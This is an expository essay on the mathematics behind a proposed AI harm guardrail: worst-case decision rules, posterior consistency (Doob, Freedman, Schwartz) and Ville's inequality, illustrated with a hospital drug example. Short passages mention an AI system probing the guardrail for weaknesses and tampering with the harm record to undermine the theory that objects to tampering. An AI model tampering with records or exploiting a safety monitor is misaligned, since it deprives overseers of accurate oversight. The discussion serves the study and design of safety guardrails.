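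The theorem shows that someone who follows the worst-case rule can have consistent preferences. But it derives the set of theories from those preferences, and the axioms do not specify which theories should be in it. A doctor satisfies the axioms whether she considers only theory A or every theory she can imagine. Because the axioms do not require the set to contain the true theory, consistency does not give the guardrail a valid bound on harm.

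Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the set of distributions in two ways. The first extends Bayesian belief by letting a person who has too little information for one prior hold several. In the second, the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, and the theorem supports Abraham Wald's minimax rule. The second interpretation is closer to the guardrail, because the guardrail's theories are candidates for the truth. Both interpretations require some way to decide which distributions are in the set.

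Updating every prior by Bayes' rule may not be enough to learn from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this problem, known as belief inertia. Suppose a person has two hypotheses and no idea how probable they are, so her set of priors includes every probability from 0 to 1 for the first. If the evidence is possible under both hypotheses, priors close enough to 0 or 1 barely move, and the updated set still covers the whole range. Her worst case therefore stays the same however much evidence she collects. To learn, she needs to start with a narrower set of priors or have some way to discard those that fit the evidence badly.

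The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a selection rule in 1982. A decision maker judges the *epistemic reliability* of each probability distribution in a class, that is, how well her information supports it. She keeps those that are reliable enough and chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility over them. In their example, Julie considers bets on tennis matches. She knows the players in one match well and judges them to be evenly matched. She knows nothing about another match. Her best estimate of the probability that a given player wins is 0.5 in both cases, but only distributions near 0.5 are reliable enough for the first match, while a wide range is reliable enough for the second. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1983) evaluates the theory against experiments on how people make decisions under ambiguity.

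Bengio and colleagues also select a set of plausible theories and then take the worst case, but they select by posterior probability rather than reliability. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007), by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, selects theories with a likelihood-ratio test. In the simplest case, the test keeps each theory whose likelihood is at least a fixed fraction of the highest likelihood. On the ward, the positive blood test was six times as probable under A as under B or T, so B and T each have a ratio of 1/6. If the required fraction is 0.1, all three theories stay. After a second positive result, the ratio falls to 1/36, and B and T drop out.

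A posterior threshold can exclude T and keep B, because T has the lower prior, whereas the likelihood-ratio test keeps both or drops both. The likelihood-ratio test is therefore less sensitive to a badly chosen prior, but it also does not favor a simple theory over an elaborate one with equal likelihood. In Epstein and Schneider's full model, a candidate includes a prior as well as a way of interpreting the data. They also allow conditions to vary between observations in ways that the data never determine, in which case some ambiguity can remain forever.

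Neither method determines how strict the cut-off should be. Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) makes it depend on the stakes. The decision maker has nested sets of distributions, and she is more confident in judgements that hold throughout a larger set. The higher the stakes, the larger the set to which she applies the worst-case rule.

Suppose the drug's side effect were only a rash, with a loss of 2 units, while the loss from withholding the drug were still 1. The threshold $C$ would rise to 0.5, but T's prediction of 0.9 would still block the drug if T stayed in the set. On Hill's account, the low stakes could justify consulting only A and B, whose highest prediction is 0.002, and the doctor would give the drug. For a severe reaction, she would consult T as well. A guardrail built on this idea would adjust both $C$ and the plausibility threshold $\alpha$ to the severity of the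 harm. A theoretical drawback is that certainty independence can fail between decisions with different stakes, because mixing an act with a constant one can lower the stakes and so change the set.

### Changes of mind

Worst-case preferences can also change predictably as information arrives. For example, the player choosing between bets III and IV might be told only whether the drawn ball is yellow, and then be allowed to switch bets. Before the draw, she prefers IV, which wins with probability 2/3. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, III wins on red and IV wins on black. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3, so she now prefers III, which has the higher worst-case probability of winning.

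So she switches to III in the only case where the choice matters. If she pays a small amount to get IV instead of III, and another to switch back, she ends up with the result of III minus at least one payment. She could have saved that money by keeping III from the start.

Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) gives a condition on the set, called *rectangularity*, that prevents such reversals when the person updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set contains every distribution made by combining one member's probabilities for the possible pieces of news with other members' conditional probabilities after each piece.

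The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. The probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability that it is red given that it is not yellow. In each original distribution, the two multiply to 1/3, since a third of the balls are red. Allowing every combination of the two makes the set rectangular, but the probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set, the lowest winning probability is 1/3 for III and 0 for IV, so the player prefers III from the start. She no longer changes her mind, but she gives up the usual choice of IV, and her set includes distributions that contradict the known number of red balls.

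She can avoid this loss if she can commit herself. If she chooses IV before the draw and then refuses to switch, she keeps both the original set and the 2/3 chance of winning. But she then has to follow a plan that she would reject based on her later worst-case calculation. Which answer is better seems to depend on whether she can bind herself, and the axioms for a single choice don't settle that.

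A case that the philosopher Adam Elga raised in 2010 shows that maxmin can lead someone to turn down a sure gain, even without new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But the worst expected result of each bet is a loss of 10, so someone who judges them separately by that standard refuses both.

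Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. Chandler replied that at least one decision rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker principle of sequential choice, and questioned why anyone should accept the stronger one. Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that some rules forbid refusing both bets. A maxmin player who looks ahead takes both, because she can foresee when offered the first bet that adding the second will turn a possible loss into a certain gain. But a guardrail that assesses each action separately can refuse two actions whose risks cancel out.

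### When learning widens the range

Evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a puzzle by Roger White. You have no idea whether a statement X is true, but your friend knows. He writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the heads and tails markings, tosses the coin, and X lands face up. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

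Before the toss, it was 1/2. If X is true, the side showing X is heads, and if X is false, it is tails. The probability of heads is now the same as the probability of X:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{X face up}) = \frac{\tfrac12 P(\text{X})}{\tfrac12} = P(\text{X}).$$

Since you know nothing about X, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If not-X had landed face up, the probability would have been $1 - P(\text{X})$, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. So seeing either side of the coin makes a precise probability of heads completely vague.

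The same thing can happen to a harm estimate. Suppose that half of all patients react to a drug and half have a blood marker. The doctors know that the patients who react are either exactly those with the marker or exactly those without it, but they don't know which. Before a patient is tested for the marker, both theories put the probability of harm at 0.5. After either result, one theory puts it at 1, so the worst-case estimate is 1. If $C$ is 0.6, the guardrail allows the drug before the test and refuses it afterwards, whatever the result.

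White took dilation as evidence against imprecise probabilities, partly because the side facing up seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. But it is irrelevant only to someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Anyone else learns something from it, and what they learn depends on their opinion about X. The marker likewise matters under both theories, but in opposite directions. The wide range accurately reflects that disagreement. In the marker example, the range need not stay wide, because recording both the marker result and the reaction of a single patient would show the hospital which theory is true.

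Dilation can also make information unwelcome, which is a harder problem. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone with precise probabilities, who can always ignore it. Suppose a player can choose between a bet on White's coin, which pays 1 on heads, and a certain payment of 0.4. Before seeing which side is up, she values the bet at 0.5 and takes it. After seeing it, she values the bet at its worst case, which is 0, and takes the 0.4. If she foresees this, she would pay up to 0.1 not to look. Similarly, in the hospital example, a doctor who wanted the guardrail to allow the drug would do better to skip the marker test.

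Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), count such behaviour against the whole approach. A defender can answer that the behaviour comes from recalculating the worst case after each piece of news. If the player compares complete plans in advance, one of them is "look, but take the bet anyway", which is worth as much as not looking, so information can never lower the worst-case value of her best plan. This answer works for a player who can stick to a plan, but a guardrail that recalculates its estimate for each action still has the problem.

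### How likely is the worst theory?

Once a theory is in the set, its probability has no further effect on a maxmin choice. Many people find this too crude. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed an alternative in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), which keeps the weights on the theories. In the notation used here, it values an act $f$ by

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\;\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_\tau[u(f)]\big).$$

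The function $\phi$ represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the formula ranks acts in the same order as the posterior average. If $\phi$ is concave, a theory with a bad expected result counts for more than its weight alone would imply.

One convenient choice is $\phi(v) = -e^{-kv}$, where a larger $k$ means more aversion to ambiguity. If $\ell_\tau$ is the expected loss from acting under theory $\tau$, acting is then as bad as a certain loss of

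$$\frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, e^{k \ell_\tau}.$$

For the drug, the expected losses under A, B and T are 0.1, 0.2 and 90 units. Dividing the equivalent loss by 100, the loss from a reaction, gives a probability of harm that can be compared with $C$.

| Aversion $k$ | Equivalent probability of harm | Decision at $C = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 (posterior average) | 0.0056 | allow |
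| 0.01 | 0.0084 | allow |
| 0.02 | 0.0135 | refuse |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | refuse |
| growing without limit (worst theory) | 0.9 | refuse |

The estimate also changes gradually with the evidence. If T's posterior falls from 0.005 to 0.0025 and B's rises by the same amount, the equivalent probability at $k = 0.02$ falls from 0.0135 to 0.0074, and the guardrail allows the drug. The worst-case estimate would not change unless T left the plausible set.

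In exchange, the smooth model needs the exact posterior weights, as the average does. It also needs a value for $k$, which can't be determined from the evidence about the drug. Its estimate summarizes preferences and isn't guaranteed to exceed the true probability of harm. At $k = 0.02$, the estimate is high enough to block the drug, but if T is true, the patient's actual risk is more than 60 times higher.

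## The bound for independent, identically distributed data

Guaranteeing that an estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm requires an assumption about how the true theory produces the data. Bengio and colleagues begin with the simplest one, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. With enough i.i.d. data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, and a bound on the probability of harm follows in a few lines of algebra.

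### The setting

Because the observations $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor for each of them:

$$P(\tau \mid z_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P_\tau(z_i).$$

The result needs three conditions on the theories:

- There are countably many, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Theories that consist of finite texts or computer programs always meet this condition.
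- They are distinct, so any two of them disagree about the probability of some observable event.
- Realizability holds, so the true theory is on the list with a positive prior.

### Why the true theory wins

Joseph Doob published the underlying theorem in 1949 with only an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. Suppose a theory is drawn at random from the prior and then generates the observations. If the theories are distinct, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates on the theory that was drawn.

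For a countable list, the proof has three steps.

1. An infinite sequence of observations identifies the theory behind it. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of any event settles at its probability under that theory, and any other theory gives a different probability to at least one event.
2. The posterior of each theory converges. If one averages over the possible next observations, using the current posterior to weight the theories' predictions, the expected posterior after the next observation equals the posterior now. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 settles down with probability 1. Its limit here is the probability of the theory given the whole infinite sequence.
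3. Since the whole sequence identifies the theory, that limit is 1 for the theory that chance picked and 0 for all the others.

The theorem allows exceptions, as long as their total prior probability is zero. That is a weakness for anyone who cares about one particular theory, namely the true one. Countability removes it. Let $F(\tau)$ be the probability that the posterior fails to concentrate on $\tau$ when $\tau$ is true. Doob's theorem then amounts to

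$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,F(\tau) = 0.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Since $P(\tau^*)$ is positive, $F(\tau^*)$ must be zero. The conclusion therefore holds for the true theory itself, even if that theory was not drawn at random from the prior.

Part (a) of Proposition 3.1 in the oracle paper is the result just proved, that with probability 1 the posterior of $\tau^*$ tends to 1. Part (b) adds that from some time $N$ onward, $\tau^*$ always has a higher posterior than any other theory. This follows because once the posterior of $\tau^*$ stays above one half, all the other theories together have less than one half. With an infinite list of theories, it would not be enough to know that the posterior of each other theory tends to 0, because different theories could keep overtaking $\tau^*$ at later times.

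### How long it takes

The logarithm of the odds between the true theory and a rival starts at its prior value and changes by one term per observation:

$$\ln\frac{P(\tau^* \mid z_{1:t})}{P(\tau \mid z_{1:t})} = \ln\frac{P(\tau^*)}{P(\tau)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{P_{\tau^*}(z_i)}{P_\tau(z_i)}.$$

Under the true theory, the average size of each term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\tau^*$ to $\tau$. This divergence is positive whenever the two theories differ, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

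Suppose that a coin is fair and that a rival theory puts its probability of heads at 0.6. Each tail raises the log odds of the true theory by $\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$, and each head lowers them by $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$. The average gain is 0.0204 nats per toss. If the prior odds are 1000 to 1 against the true theory, the log odds must rise by $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats to reach even odds, which takes about 340 tosses on average.

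| True probability of the event | Rival's probability | Average gain per observation (nats) | Observations to overturn odds of 1000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0204 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 34,500 |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.00000039 | 18 million |

The last row is the worrying one for safety. A theory that puts the rate of a very rare accident at half its true value can remain more probable than the true theory through millions of observations, because nearly all of them contain no accident and barely distinguish the two theories.

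The log odds of the fair coin also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about $0.2\sqrt{n}$ nats after $n$ tosses. After 340 tosses, the rival therefore still has the higher posterior probability about half the time. After about 950 tosses, the fair coin has the higher posterior with a probability of 98 per cent. Even then, the rival's posterior could temporarily exceed the fair coin's again, and $N$ is the time after which that never happens.

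Proposition 3.1 gives no rate of convergence. Bengio and colleagues point out that the central limit theorem would give one if the variances of the terms had a common upper limit over all theories. But a list of theories might also contain coins with probabilities of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, and the closer a rival is to the truth, the more observations it can take to distinguish the two. A rate for the whole list would also depend on how little prior weight the closest rivals have.

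A learner can predict accurately long before it can choose the correct theory. If a countable class contains the true theory, and that theory has prior $w$, then the posterior average has a total expected squared error of at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the whole infinite sequence. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* notes that the corresponding bound for predicting from the single most probable theory is exponentially larger. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives this larger bound as order $1/w$, with an example showing that it can't be improved in general. If the true theory takes 30 bits to write down and has a prior of $2^{-30}$, then $\ln(1/w)$ is about 21 and $1/w$ is about a billion. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* notes that, for large classes, the $1/w$ bound is too large to be useful in practice.

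These figures concern errors in predicting observations, so they don't directly give $N$. Still, they are a bad sign for any guarantee that, like the harm bound, begins only when the true theory is the most probable one.

### The product rule

Proposition 3.3 concerns the following rule. For a context $x$ and data $D$, choose the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability,

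$$\tilde\tau \in \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D),$$

and use the harm probability of that theory, $P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$, as the estimate.

For the drug on the ward, the products are 0.0009 for A, 0.00019 for B and 0.0045 for T. The rule chooses T, so the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the drug. Dividing the three products by their sum gives the posteriors that the theories would have if the patient took the drug and reacted severely. So the rule chooses the theory that would be most probable if the action did harm. It needs no plausibility threshold, and it doesn't need the denominator of Bayes' rule because that is the same for every theory.

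In a February 2024 post, Bengio proposed an earlier version that rejects an action if the product itself exceeds a threshold for any theory. With a threshold of 0.01, that version would allow the drug, because T's small posterior reduces the product to 0.0045. In the later rule, the posterior affects which theory the guardrail uses but doesn't scale down that theory's harm probability.

The proof is short. Write $w(\tau)$ for the posterior of a theory and $h(\tau)$ for its harm probability in the context at hand. After time $N$,

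$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than $\tau^*$, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the highest product. Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$, which is positive, gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues first prove this as Lemma 3.2, for any bounded quantity $h$ that is never negative. Proposition 3.3 is the case where $h$ is a harm probability. The lemma would also apply to the expected loss from an action, if losses have an upper limit. The upper limit on $h$ ensures that a highest product exists. Only finitely many theories can have a posterior above any given positive level, so the products can't keep rising towards a value that none of them reaches.

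The time $N$ comes from part (b) of Proposition 3.1, which is only about posteriors, so $N$ doesn't depend on $h$ and therefore doesn't depend on the context. Once $N$ has passed, the bound holds in every context at once, even for an action that an AI system has picked by studying the data for weaknesses in the guardrail. However, the observations must keep coming from the same distribution. If the system's actions influence what the guardrail observes next, and the system changes its behaviour as it learns, the data are no longer i.i.d. Bengio and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic.

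The posterior average does nearly as well under these assumptions, because it approaches the true probability of harm as the posterior of $\tau^*$ approaches 1. But unlike the product rule, which can't be too low after $N$, it can remain slightly too low forever.

### Before time $N$

Proposition 3.1 establishes that $N$, the time at which the guarantee begins, exists with probability 1, but nobody can calculate $N$ because it depends on the unknown true theory and on the particular observations. A posterior that strongly favors one theory does not show that $N$ has passed. In the coin example, 100 tosses typically provide only 2 of the 6.9 nats of evidence required in favor of the fair coin, and the false theory still has a posterior of about 0.99.

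Before $N$, the rule can badly underestimate the probability of harm. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.1, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.05 and predicts certain harm. All the other theories predict no harm. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, which gives 0.09 for the false theory and 0.05 for the true one. It therefore selects the false theory, although the true one is more cautious, and estimates 0.1 for an action that is certain to do harm. The posterior average is 0.14, which is closer to the truth but still far too low.

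The proof does limit the size of the error. The second inequality above holds at any time, and dividing it by $w(\tau^*)$ gives

$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \frac{w(\tilde\tau)}{w(\tau^*)}\,h(\tilde\tau).$$

The estimate can be too low by at most a factor equal to the chosen theory's posterior probability divided by the true theory's. In the example, that factor is 18, and the estimate is actually too low by a factor of 10. If the true theory has a posterior probability of at least one third, the estimate is at least half the true probability of harm.

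The rule may also work before $N$. If T is true on the ward, the rule chooses it even though it is the least probable of the three theories, because A and B predict so little harm.

### After time $N$

From time $N$ onwards the estimate is never too low, but for safe actions it can be far too high. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.999 and gives harm a probability of 0.0001, while a rival theory has the remaining 0.001 and gives harm a probability of 1. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its probability of harm gives about 0.0001 for the true theory and 0.001 for the rival, so the rule selects the rival and the estimate is 1. This is 10,000 times the true probability, while the posterior average is only about 0.0011.

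For any one action with some risk, this overcaution eventually ends. The rivals' posteriors shrink towards zero until the true theory has the highest product and the estimate is exactly right. In this example, the odds in favour of the true theory have to rise from 999 to 1 to more than 10,000 to 1. If each observation adds 0.0204 nats, as in the coin example, that takes about 113 more observations on average. With a true harm probability of one in a billion, it would take about 680 more observations.

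If an action carries no risk, the estimated probability of harm may stay too high however much data is collected. The true theory's product is then zero, so any rival that predicts some chance of harm has a higher product as long as its posterior is positive. In the coin example, every sequence of tosses is possible under both theories, so the rival's posterior never reaches zero. If the rival predicts certain harm from a safe action, the estimate is 1 after ten tosses and after ten billion. This is consistent with the proposition, which bounds the estimate only from below.

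### Theories that no observation can separate

A theory in this setting is a distribution over observations, and its harm probabilities are specified separately. Two theories can therefore have the same distribution over observations but different harm probabilities. Such a pair violates the distinctness condition, and the posterior odds between the two theories never change.

Theories B and T on the ward are such a pair if the doctors can observe only repeated blood tests. Suppose that T is true. More tests will eliminate A and leave B and T with posteriors of 0.95 and 0.05. For the original drug, the rule correctly chooses T, since T's product of 0.045 is far above B's 0.0019. But suppose another drug causes a severe reaction with probability 0.05 under B and 0.9 under T. B's product is then 0.0475, slightly above T's 0.045. The rule therefore chooses B and gives a risk of 0.05 when the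 true risk is 0.9, and more blood tests will never correct this error.

Merging B and T into a single theory would restore distinctness. The merged theory would need one harm probability for the second drug, and the natural choice is the weighted mean, about 0.09. The proposition would then guarantee an estimate of at least 0.09, which is of little use to a patient whose risk is 0.9.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a pair of theories of this kind. In one, $H$ is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, $H$ is 1 when the record shows that harm has occurred. While the record is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't favour either. If the recording ever fails, the data will match the theory about the record and begin to count against the theory about actual harm. A system that tampers with the record would therefore reduce the plausibility of the theory about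 actual harm, which is the one that gives grounds for objecting to tampering.

### Uncountably many theories

Many ordinary models have a parameter that can take any value in a range, such as a coin's probability of heads. These values are uncountable, and a smooth prior gives each one probability zero. The argument from countability then fails, because $P(\tau^*)$ is zero. The posterior probability of the exact truth is also always zero, so statisticians instead call the posterior consistent if it concentrates in every neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

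The product rule would also have to change, since every product would be zero. Using probability densities instead would make the choice of theory depend on an arbitrary decision, such as whether to describe a coin by its probability of heads or its odds.

Doob's theorem still holds, except on a set of parameter values with total prior probability zero. Miller considers this good enough for many practical models. If there are finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set of exceptions has zero volume. But he agrees with critics that the theorem can't establish whether a given parameter value is an exception. The theorem is also less informative when there are infinitely many parameters, because the set of exceptions can then be very large.

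David Freedman showed in the 1960s that the posterior can concentrate on a false distribution in that case. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes one of his constructions, in which the observations are positive integers. The prior puts half its weight on any chosen false distribution $Q$ that gives every integer a positive probability, and spreads the other half over distributions that each give at least one integer zero probability. Such distributions can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely, so every neighbourhood of the truth gets some prior weight. But if every integer is possible under the true distribution, every integer eventually appears in the data, and its first appearance eliminates all the distributions that gave it zero probability. With a suitable choice of weights, the whole posterior ends up on $Q$.

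This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.1, because the true distribution has a prior of zero. Freedman's earlier example, from 1963, even used a countable list of theories. A guardrail therefore can't rely on theories that come arbitrarily close to the truth, and the proposition needs the truth itself to be on the list.

Some statisticians objected that Freedman had needed to know the truth to build his 1963 prior. He answered in 1965 with a general result that, among all pairs of a true distribution on the integers and a prior, those with a consistent posterior form a *meagre* set, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) notes that the bad priors can still be a small set in the sense of measure theory, so whether inconsistency is typical depends on which sense is used. Persi Diaconis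 and Freedman later found inconsistency even in models where the quantity of interest is a single location.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives a less contrived example, which Linero came across while reviewing another researcher's work. An analyst has a prior guess $H_0$ about a distribution and wants to learn from the data how far to trust it. The standard prior for this purpose, a Dirichlet process, produces distributions under which exact values repeat, but less often when $H_0$ is trusted more. Real continuous data contain no repeats, so they push the estimated trust in $H_0$ upwards. If the prior on the degree of trust has an exponential tail with rate 1, the posterior converges to a mixture of about 68 per cent the true distribution and 32 per cent $H_0$. With a heavier tail, it converges to $H_0$, as if there had been no data. With a light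 enough tail, it converges to the true distribution.

Lorraine Schwartz had already found conditions that exclude such cases in 1965. The prior must give positive weight to the theories within any given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth, and statistical tests must be able to tell the truth from the theories outside a given neighbourhood of it. The posterior then concentrates in that neighbourhood. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) points out that Schwartz's theorem improves on Doob's because it covers every truth that meets the conditions. Freedman's construction fails her condition on the prior, because a theory that rules out an integer that can in fact occur has an infinite divergence from the truth, however close it otherwise looks.

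Under Schwartz's conditions, the posterior probability outside the neighbourhood also falls exponentially with the number of observations, as Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008) explain in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*. They had believed that consistent posteriors for i.i.d. data always converge this fast, but found a counterexample. Schwartz's condition on the prior isn't necessary for consistency. Kleijn gives the example of a distribution on an interval of known width but unknown position. Any error in the position makes the divergence infinite, so no prior meets the condition, yet the posterior is consistent.

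The most precise result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which applies to smooth families of theories with finitely many parameters. With enough data, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. For a fair coin, its standard deviation is about $0.5/\sqrt{t}$, or 0.005 after 10,000 tosses. A guardrail could then take the highest harm probability over a region that contains nearly all of the posterior probability, instead of looking for a single theory. Kleijn proves that, with a suitable prior, slightly enlarged regions of this kind contain the truth with a probability that tends to 1, even in many models with infinitely many parameters. Like Proposition 3.3, this result concerns the limit and doesn't establish how much data is enough.

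## The bound for sequential data

A guardrail on a working system learns from data that the system helps to produce. If the AI system on the ward gives a drug only to patients who look robust, the hospital's records will mostly show how robust patients react to it. If the system learns from those records and changes its choices, it changes which patients appear in later records. The observations therefore depend on one another, and their distribution shifts over time. The bound for such data holds from the first observation, without a waiting time $N$, but it has a small probability of failing.

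### Why the true theory may never win

When a program's outputs affect the situations it meets later, those situations may come to look nothing like the ones in its training. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier theory of imitation learning covered only environments that restart. That theory would apply to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not to one that has only a single car.

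Bengio and colleagues drop both the restarts and the independence. A theory now gives the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, and its likelihood $P_\tau(z_{1:t})$ is the product

$$P_\tau(z_1)\; P_\tau(z_2 \mid z_1)\; P_\tau(z_3 \mid z_1, z_2) \cdots P_\tau(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

Such a theory can describe a changing world, or a learner whose behaviour changes. Bayes' rule works as before. The list of theories must still be countable and contain the true theory with a positive prior, but the theories no longer have to be distinct. Since the same theory may appear more than once, priors and posteriors are assigned to positions on the list, and $i^*$ is the position of the true theory.

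With sequential data, the posterior may never concentrate on the truth. When data are i.i.d., any difference between two theories affects every observation, so the evidence keeps growing. In a sequence, the difference may affect only one observation, or appear only in situations that never arise. On the ward, blood tests can't distinguish theories B and T, and a guardrail that always refuses the drug never gets any evidence about its effects.

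### A floor under the true theory's posterior

Bengio and colleagues therefore prove something weaker, which is that the posterior of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. The proof follows the reciprocal of that posterior,

$$W_t = \frac{1}{P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})}.$$

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, $W$ starts at 100. It falls towards 1 as evidence for the true theory comes in, and it rises when the evidence is misleading.

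Let $m(z)$ be the posterior average probability that the next observation is $z$, and let $P_*(z)$ be its probability under the true theory, both given the data so far. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by $P_*(z)/m(z)$, so it multiplies $W_t$ by $m(z)/P_*(z)$. The expected value of $W_{t+1}$ under the true theory is then

$$\sum_{z:\,P_*(z)>0} P_*(z)\, W_t\, \frac{m(z)}{P_*(z)} \;=\; W_t \sum_{z:\,P_*(z)>0} m(z) \;\le\; W_t.$$

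The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of probabilities that $m$ gives to different observations, which can't exceed 1. So $W$ never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale* (Lemma 4.1). The expectation here uses the true theory's probabilities, whereas the martingale in Doob's theorem used those of the posterior average.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the true theory has a posterior of 0.2. $W$ is then 5. Heads would raise it to 7.4 and tails would lower it to 2.6. Heads and tails each have a true probability of one half, so the expected value of $W$ after the toss is still 5.

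A limit on the average is enough to limit the extremes. Markov's inequality gives a limit for any single time: the probability that $W_t$ is at least $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$. But a guardrail works at every step, and adding up these probabilities over many steps would soon give a total above 1. Jean Ville proved a stronger result in his 1939 thesis, which *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. For any supermartingale that is never negative, *Ville's inequality* states that

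$$P\Big(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \lambda\Big) \;\le\; \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof:

1. Follow $W$ until it first reaches $\lambda$, and freeze it there. The frozen process doesn't rise in expectation either, so its expected value at any time $n$ is at most $W_0$.
2. In every run that has reached $\lambda$ by time $n$, the frozen value is at least $\lambda$. In all other runs it is at least zero. Its expected value is therefore at least $\lambda$ times the probability of reaching $\lambda$ by time $n$.
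3. That probability is therefore at most $W_0/\lambda$. Since this holds for every $n$, it also limits the probability of ever reaching $\lambda$.

Here $W_0$ is $1/P(i^*)$. Setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(i^*))$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, which gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(i^* \mid z_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(i^*) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.0005.

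### The floor as a bet

Bengio and colleagues explain the result with a stock whose price is $W_t$. The price never rises in expectation, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the stock. The price starts at 100, and the posterior reaches the floor when the price reaches 2,000. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2,000, someone could buy at 100, sell at 2,000 if the price got there, and receive more than 100 on average. Since no such expected profit is possible, the posterior has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching the floor.

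Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, develop a related account in which a gambler bets against a theory at the odds that the theory implies. The link comes from writing out Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(i^*)}{P(i^* \mid z_{1:t})} \;=\; \frac{\sum_j P(j)\,P_{\tau_j}(z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}.$$

The right-hand side is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each observation according to the posterior average, at the odds given by the true theory. The true theory's posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior only if this gambler's money grows twentyfold, which is unlikely because the odds are fair. Ville called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it limits the chance that a gambler with one unit of capital ever wins all the casino's money.

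### How low the posterior can go

In general, the lower bound cannot be much higher. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories about a sequence of zeros and ones. The first observation is 1 with probability $\delta$ under the true theory and with probability 1 under the rival. Under both theories, every later observation is a fair coin toss.

Take $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of 0.01 for the true theory. With probability 0.95 the first observation is 0, which eliminates the rival. With probability 0.05 it is 1, and the posterior of the true theory becomes

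$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.000505.$$

This is just above the floor of 0.0005. No later observation can distinguish the theories, so the posterior stays at 0.000505 forever. The example also shows that a true theory can remain improbable however much data is observed.

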